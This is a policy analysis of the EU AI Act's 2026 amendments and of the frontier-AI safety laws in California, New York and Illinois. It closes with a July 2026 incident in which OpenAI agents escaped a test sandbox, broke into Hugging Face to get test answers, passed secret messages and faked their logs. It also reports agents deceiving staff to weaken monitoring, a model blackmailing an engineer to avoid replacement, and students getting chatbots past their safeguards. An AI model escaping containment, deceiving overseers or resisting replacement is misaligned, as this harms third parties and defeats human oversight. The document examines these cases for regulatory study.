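Lawmakers nearly ran out of time to amend the Act. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but disagreed about the list of regulated products. The European Parliament (2026) approved the agreed text on 16 June, and the member states followed on 29 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied.

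| Part of the Act | Class | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bans in the 2024 text | Varies by ban | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Systemic-risk duties for general-purpose models | Anticipatory | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | Varies by use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Mostly anticipatory | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
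| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual images | Reactive | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay will leave more high-risk systems exempt even after the duties begin. Under a grace period in the Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, and the Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the duties. A supplier who launches a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

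Because the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the duty to report serious incidents involving such systems will not, in practice, apply to any system before December 2027.

Other changes narrowed the Act. Legislators tightened the definition of a "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Companies must now take measures to support AI knowledge among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure that this knowledge is sufficient.

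Some suppliers of systems on the Annex III list can decide for themselves that their system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to exempt them from registering such systems in an EU database, but according to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty in a simpler form.

The legislators also left the definition of "serious incident" unchanged, although they rewrote the definition of "safety component" in the same article because companies found it unclear. The breach of Hugging Face came too late to influence them, but the criticism from 2024 came early enough for them to consider it.

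### Reasons for the delay, and objections

The main official reason for the delay was that the standards were late. Without them, companies would have had to prove compliance before the technical meaning of compliance was settled. Many member states had also been slow to set up their supervisory authorities. In recital 40 of the Omnibus, EU legislators concluded that these delays could raise costs so much that the original date was no longer justified. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from another law firm, also cites the late standards as a reason for the extension.

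Competitiveness was the other reason for the changes. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that the EU's digital rules were holding back its companies. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-machine maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Legislators also cited competitiveness and innovation in the Omnibus's recitals.

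More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions objected in November 2025 to the wider package of digital reforms, which they saw as a rollback of people's rights. In a January 2026 opinion on the AI proposal, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in principle but opposed ending the registration duty and asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

Another objection is that the delay rewarded the people responsible for it. Governments had missed the deadline for naming their authorities, and industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards. If missed deadlines can postpone a law, its opponents have little reason to meet them. Still, enforcing the duties in August 2026 without standards would probably have favoured large companies, which can pay lawyers to interpret general requirements. A shorter delay for uses with a known record of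 harm would have addressed both concerns better than a single date for all the listed uses.

### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

Parliament and the member states added this ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal in the spring of 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale in January. The recitals cite the "widespread use" of AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material, and call such material a form of abuse, particularly of women. They do not mention Grok. The ban is reactive because the legislators cited harm that had already happened, although they described a practice rather than one event.

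The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person engaged in sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

For suppliers, there are two ways to break the ban. The simpler one is to offer a system intended to produce such material. But a supplier of a general image generator also breaks it if the following are all true:

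1. Users can produce the material reproducibly, and without significant technical changes to the system.
2. The supplier could reasonably have foreseen this.
3. The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

People and organisations that use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

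The clause is fairly careful for one that legislators added within months of a scandal. It does not ban image generators, and the recitals say that companies may still develop the underlying technical abilities. Much of the care came from the existing Act, which already had the concepts of foreseeable misuse and placing a system on the market, as well as authorities to enforce them. The Omnibus was already on its way through Parliament when the Grok images appeared, so legislators did not have to start a new law. The weak point is the phrase "reasonable and adequate". The recitals suggest measures such as filtering training data and blocking certain requests, but authorities and courts will have to decide how much is enough. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, so there is no record of enforcement yet.

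### One regulation, two outcomes

The Omnibus allows an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of rule because the same legislators dealt with both in one text. They postponed duties that had never applied to anyone and banned a product whose victims had been in the news. The ban began to apply about eleven months after the Grok images. If the new date holds, the stand-alone high-risk duties will begin more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. This pattern is consistent with the idea that rules made in advance are hardest to keep when their costs begin.

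However, the ban was also much easier to adopt and to comply with. Few companies depend on selling sexual images of people who have not agreed to them, and fewer would defend the business in public. The high-risk duties affect banks, schools, police forces, employers and all their suppliers. They also prescribe how a company must develop, document and monitor a system, while the ban concerns one kind of output, which a company can block without waiting for a standards committee.

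The parts of the Act that were not delayed help to distinguish between these explanations. The systemic-risk duties stayed in force, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule in August 2026. If legislators had postponed duties because the harm was hypothetical, these should have been among the first they postponed. The duties apply to only a few companies, and a code of practice had been available since July 2025. Legislators also kept the ban on manipulative systems, which is anticipatory too.

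The list of postponed uses supports the same conclusion. It includes hiring and police work, where AI had a record of harm before the Commission wrote its proposal, and court uses with almost no such record. Legislators delayed the rules for all of them by sixteen months.

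## State laws against AI catastrophes that had not happened: California, New York and Illinois

In 2025 and 2026, California, New York and Illinois passed laws for the few companies that train frontier models. The duties in these laws closely resemble those the AI Act sets for models with systemic risk. All three laws address catastrophes with no precedent, such as an attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design.

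### What lawmakers had in place of an incident

The sponsors could not point to victims, so they relied heavily on laboratory tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, a July 2025 analysis for legislators, describes several. In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students took less than an hour to get around the safeguards of various chatbots and use the chatbots to identify four pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In an invented scenario, Anthropic researchers let the model Claude 4 learn that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail the engineer.

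Company safety policies made such results easier to interpret. Many developers had published policies with thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability at which they would add safeguards, and by spring 2025 some reported that their models were close. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected these reports. OpenAI wrote in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for help with cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

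The Assembly committee also cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computation to train as models had in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. It quoted the *International AI Safety Report*, the work of nearly 100 experts, on an "evidence dilemma" that closely resembles Collingridge's.

The tests showed what models could do under artificial conditions, but not how likely a catastrophe was. Experts who read the same results disagreed widely. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some thought such harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

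### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 basic arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had duties at each stage:

1. Before training, it had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely.
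2. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
3. An independent auditor would check that it complied with the law.

The bill would have let the state attorney general hold developers liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computation used in training, and 30% for repeat offences. A new state board would have updated the definitions, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a model covered by the bill.

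Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

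His other objection was about evidence. He agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted a law based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which roughly means evidence of what models can do and how fast they are improving. He seemed more comfortable regulating familiar harms, since he pointed out that he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in the previous 30 days.

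These objections called for different remedies. If size was the wrong test, the next bill should also have covered small models and dangerous uses. The objection about evidence called for a study first, and Newsom commissioned one.

### From the expert report to SB 53

The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, took no position on any bill.

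The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, argued that evidence should include simulations, tests and comparisons with past technologies as well as observed harm. As an example, it said that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. The analogy is imperfect because physicists had a well-tested theory of what a bomb would do. AI has no comparable theory, and the report itself describes methods for evaluating models as immature.

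Tobacco and oil companies knew from internal research that their products were dangerous and misrepresented those dangers to the public. AI developers are similarly likely to be the first to know what their models can do. On a 2024 index of their openness, they scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduced risks and 15% for disclosing their models' effects after release. The report therefore favoured published safety information, protection for whistleblowers, assessments by outsiders and a system for reporting incidents. These measures would also produce some of the evidence needed for later rules.

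In July 2025, Wiener rewrote SB 53, a bill he had introduced in January, to follow the report. That month, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) compared it with similar bills in New York and Michigan, all of which focused on transparency. Wiener left out SB 1047's liability for harm, compulsory shutdown capability, ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and new state board. Developers would have to explain their precautions, but the state would not judge whether those were good enough.

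Amendments in early September weakened the bill further. They were meant to address opponents' concerns, according to a second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September. The amendments removed independent audits, due to start in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend that the legislature make such changes.

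Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as a response to the experts' recommendations, but the law follows them only in part. The experts had called outside assessment essential, and SB 53 does not make audits compulsory. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on a company's size, because small firms such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models, but SB 53 has a revenue threshold. Business groups that wanted the bill amended also argued against thresholds based on company size.

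SB 53 also did not address Newsom's first objection. It uses the same computation threshold as SB 1047 and places its heaviest duties on an even narrower group of companies. The report gave him better evidence than he had in 2024, but the bill's lighter duties probably mattered at least as much to his decision to sign.

### What SB 53 requires

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

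A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it reduces the risks, responds to incidents, and protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it). The developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, but it must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

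Some risks arise before release, when only the developer's own staff can use a model. Large developers must therefore send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and due every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. This rule covers internal use more clearly than the AI Act, whose application to purely internal models is uncertain.

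Developers may not retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The September amendments removed contractors, so outside testers must rely on other laws for protection.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the limit for a first offence would have been roughly $10 million or more, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

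### What counts as a critical safety incident

The definition depends on another term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
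- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Between July and September 2025, legislators changed the definitions of all four kinds of critical safety incident, mostly by requiring more harm before a developer has to report one.

| Event | Harm required in the July 2025 bill | Harm required in the signed law |
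| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, alters them or steals them | None | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death, bodily injury or financial damage | Death or bodily injury |
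| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | None, but the event must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The Assembly committee had also proposed a fifth kind in July, which would have applied when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds. The state would then have learned about a risk before anything went wrong, but the signed law does not include this kind.

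If criminals copied the weights of a frontier model but had not yet used them, the July text would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days. The signed law requires the developer to report the theft only once somebody is killed or hurt, even though the state could do most to prevent harm before then.

### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, before California passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and required "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of a disaster. It also barred them from releasing models that posed such risks. Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

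Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and reduced the fines. The act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with revenue above $500 million, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws*.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed its breach. The act's main addition is the independent audit that California had removed. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither California nor New York requires one. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the duties on frameworks and audits take effect later. Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring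 Annual Third‑Party Audits for Frontier AI* gives the reporting deadline and the maximum penalty.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
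| Agency in charge | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three laws define a critical safety incident identically (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). From 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will therefore in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline for most incidents. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result essentially a national framework. The disadvantage is that all three laws have the same gaps.

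Illinois's auditors must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They assess a company's internal controls and whether it substantially complies with the act. The company must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit. But the audits mainly check whether a company keeps its own commitments, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A company could therefore pass easily with a weak framework or fail with an ambitious one.

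### Writing a rule without a case

Legislators could specify who had to comply because computation and revenue can be measured before any harm occurs. They could also require developers to write down their precautions because the leading developers already did. In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing. It argued that a law was still useful because competition might otherwise tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. Legislators could therefore use existing company practice as a template, much as the AI Act's drafters had used product-safety law.

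The state laws could not specify which safeguards are sufficient. An accident investigation can identify the part that failed, and the next law can require a better one. California had no such investigation to learn from, so it let developers decide which safeguards were sufficient. This was reasonable for a first law, since a detailed technical standard written in 2025 would soon have been outdated. But *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the California experts' own view that transparency alone is insufficient.

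Legislators also had to guess what a catastrophe would look like. Suppose the staff of an electricity company follow a frontier model's bad advice and cause a blackout that kills 60 people. The model did not help with a weapon, act without oversight or evade anyone's control, so the deaths would probably not count as a catastrophic risk that came true. A law written after such a blackout would almost certainly have covered it. The death thresholds were guesses too, because legislators had no record of past AI disasters from which to judge whether 50 or 100 was better.

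Bills with high thresholds were nonetheless easier to pass. Few companies would argue in public that they should be allowed to keep a mass killing secret, and a duty that applies only to such events requires almost nothing of them in an ordinary year. A high threshold also lets legislators avoid arguing over whether everyday failures, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice, belong in the same law. The Assembly committee listed the narrower incident categories among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly finds that the most demanding state bills made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

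The reporting duty does little for the laws' main purpose. The California experts wanted incident reports so that government could learn from near misses as well as injuries. If a model contributed to more than 50 deaths, the state would very likely hear of it without a report. The state has other sources of early information, including the internal-use summaries and whistleblowers, and a broad duty could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports. However, developers carry out and summarise the internal assessments themselves, and whistleblowers take a personal risk.

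Arnold and Llerena propose that less burdensome duties should cover more kinds of events. A short report takes a company little effort, so they would require one for a wide range of events, including model theft and loss of control that have hurt nobody. They would keep the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They also want regulators to have limited power to adjust the list of events as they learn which ones matter, much as the NIH could adjust its rules for recombinant DNA.

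## The first real test: AI agents breach Hugging Face in July 2026

On 16 July 2026, ten days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. The company runs a public platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model the agents ran on. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) traced the attack to its own models.

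OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the models to a test environment without open internet access. The models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack another company. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, and the other was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never meant to release.

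The models took about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for legislators that cites Politico for the figure. OpenAI later let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. The news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to leave one another secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack.

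The damage was modest. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. The company had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also used accounts on four other online services. Nobody was hurt, but this was an incident rather than a near miss because the agents broke into someone else's systems.

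### The state laws, element by element

Only California's law was in force in July 2026. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so the answer would be the same under their laws from 2027. The definition has four categories.

*Access to model weights.* The agents were after test answers rather than weights, and nobody was injured, so this category does not apply.

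The agents' conduct closely fits the law's category of a catastrophic risk that comes true, because the law lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe. But the damage was far below the 50 deaths or $1 billion that the category requires.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, OpenAI's representative declined to say whether the company had lost control of its models. According to a transcript published by CalMatters, he said that the term has technical and legal meanings and that the answer depends partly on whether humans could have contained the model. The answer did not affect the reporting duty, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 version of the bill, the cost of Hugging Face's repairs would probably have been enough to make a loss of control reportable.

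*Deception of the developer.* No injury is necessary here, but four things must all be true.

1. *The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.* When Arnold and Llerena examined the question in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden anything, and the models might simply have used every available means of solving the task. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue.
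2. *It did so to get around controls or monitoring.* The agents left an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them, and a false log makes monitoring less reliable. This is probably true as well.
3. *It happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and their reading is closer to the text. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking against set targets. It had not designed it to elicit deception, or an attack on a real company.
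4. *It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with limited costs and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

On the other hand, OpenAI itself called the incident "unprecedented" and wrote that it implied the hacking abilities its models had shown in tests also worked in real settings. But almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk somewhat, and the law does not say how much of an increase is material, or compared with what. A company could therefore defend a decision not to report.

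California officials agreed that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He did not say which element was missing. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was questioning him, listed the thresholds as deaths, injuries and damage, and the California Assembly briefing describes the law similarly. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor the briefing mentions deception, the only category that could have applied. The hearing took place before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August.

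The 15-day reporting deadline had passed by the time METR's finding about the logs became public. The duty to report therefore depends on facts that may take weeks to establish, even though a report is meant to help the state establish them. The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the existing laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

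State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it could have led to mandatory audits and further measures to prevent a loss of control. They may be right about the bill's audit and shutdown requirements, which would have applied without any incident. It is less certain that the reporting duty would have applied, because SB 1047 also defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

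### The European definition

Since August 2025, the EU had required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. Three of the four harms the requirement covers seem not to apply, since nobody died or fell ill, Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and the agents destroyed no physical property.

That leaves breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. If the agents had taken Europeans' personal data, a regulator might have argued that this breached data protection law. Without such a finding, the Act's own text probably did not require a report.

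The Commission's 2025 guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, lead to the opposite answer. Both add serious cybersecurity breaches, and an attack by models on another company's live systems easily qualifies as one. GPT-5.6 Sol was also already public. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for staying silent, because it is uncertain whether the Act covers purely internal models.

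The Commission's wider reading of the law would not bind a court, and the Commission could not enforce the duty until August 2026, a few weeks after the breach. But it had been able to adopt that reading without another vote by legislators, which California's emergency office could not do. Snow told the hearing that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they had to change.

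### Incidents that surfaced late or by accident

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and on 30 July reported three in which Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed an incident. Snow told legislators that the public knew about these cases because the companies had chosen to disclose them, not because a law had required it.

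Some cases took longer to become public. In May, two months before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the hijacking when a Reuters investigation linked the company to it, and that SB 53 did not cover the incident. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed US and Australian government websites, and on 2 October it disclosed another hack of an Australian government site. A government that learns from a press release that a company's AI has entered its website has little reason to trust voluntary disclosure. A report filed in California might not have reached Australia either.

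An incident disclosed in October is closer to California's deception category than the Hugging Face breach was. According to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reported that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring. The exception for evaluations would not apply because the agents were doing ordinary work, so whether the incident falls within the category depends only on whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did not, the category covers very little, because it is hard to think of a clearer case of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

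Legislators could not tell how well the law was working. At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether the state's portal had received any reports, and he answered that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### How governments responded

The first bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, appeared in Congress two days after OpenAI's announcement. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to do so. The bill would also require companies to report incidents, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026).

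The sponsors' posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach, according to Virtualization Review's *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (2026). The draft is therefore anticipatory, although the sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. If Congress passes the bill because of the breach, the law will be mixed. The idea was also older than the draft, since SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability two years earlier. As Kingdon's theory predicts, the sponsors had a solution ready when the breach drew attention to it.

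Six House members from both parties proposed a second bill within days. It would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Without a date for the first draft, it is unclear whether the bill was written before or after the breach, but legislators rarely design an accreditation scheme in a few days, so drafting may have begun earlier.

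In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed standards to help companies identify the agents on their networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but that the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents.

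In early September, California enacted SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which sets one up for registering AI auditors. Both bills date from February 2025, about 17 months before the breach, so the breach cannot have prompted either draft. The laws are mixed if the breach persuaded legislators to pass them, and otherwise anticipatory. The timing makes some influence plausible, but after a year and a half in the legislature, the bills may simply have reached their final votes.

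*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and outside auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord appears reactive because it followed a month of disclosures, but it is voluntary, and Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month.

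A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is easier to classify as reactive. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that it would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Hawley had already demanded details of the Hugging Face incident and called OpenAI's test "reckless", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

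| Response | Date in 2026 | Class | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | Anticipatory draft | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| House bill on security audits | Late July | Unsettled | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill on agent standards | September | Appears reactive | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in early September | Anticipatory or mixed | Mainly evaluators and auditors |
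| Two Senate bills | Blocked in September | Never became rules | Nobody |
| White House accord | 29 September | Appears reactive | Nobody by law |
| Hawley and Murphy's liability bill | Reported 1 October | Reactive | Nobody unless Congress passes it |
| FTC subpoenas | October | Older law, enforced after incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Federal practices for handling incidents | 16 October | Appears reactive | Nobody |
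| California's lawsuit | 16 November | Older law, enforced after incidents | OpenAI, if the state wins |

The FTC ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about the incidents and their safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. It was looking for violations of consumer protection law, which Congress wrote long before AI agents existed. Three federal agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of agents, including limits on agents' access to tools and networks.

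California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also turned to older law. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports that he first subpoenaed the company. On 16 November he sued it for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored signs that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that Bonta is singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

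The legal pressure on OpenAI has thus come mostly from general laws. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. His claim that OpenAI flouted its own safety policies resembles SB 53's requirement that a developer follow its published framework. But a claim under SB 53 would depend on what the framework promised, whereas unfair competition law does not require the state to identify a matching promise or a critical safety incident. General laws are useful when legislators did not foresee an event, but they are applied late, and a court may take years to decide what they mean for AI.

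### Better triggers, earlier reports and power to investigate

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the breach. Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI offer the most developed proposals for strengthening the law.

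They want reports to depend less on concepts such as deception and loss of control, which are difficult to prove. Either would still be enough to require a report, but developers would also report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. These are easier to observe than a model's intentions, though a developer could still decide that it had expected an event. A clearer rule would require a report whenever a model enters a computer system without the owner's permission. Developers can often check this in their logs, and the rule would cover both the Hugging Face breach and the German website case.

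They also want reports before anyone is hurt. The summer's events support this. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and Snow told legislators that the company had noticed similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before a third party's systems were breached but had not fixed the problem in time. An early report might have led the state to ask questions in June. But a small office might also have left it unread, so a reporting duty would do little without staff who understand the reports.

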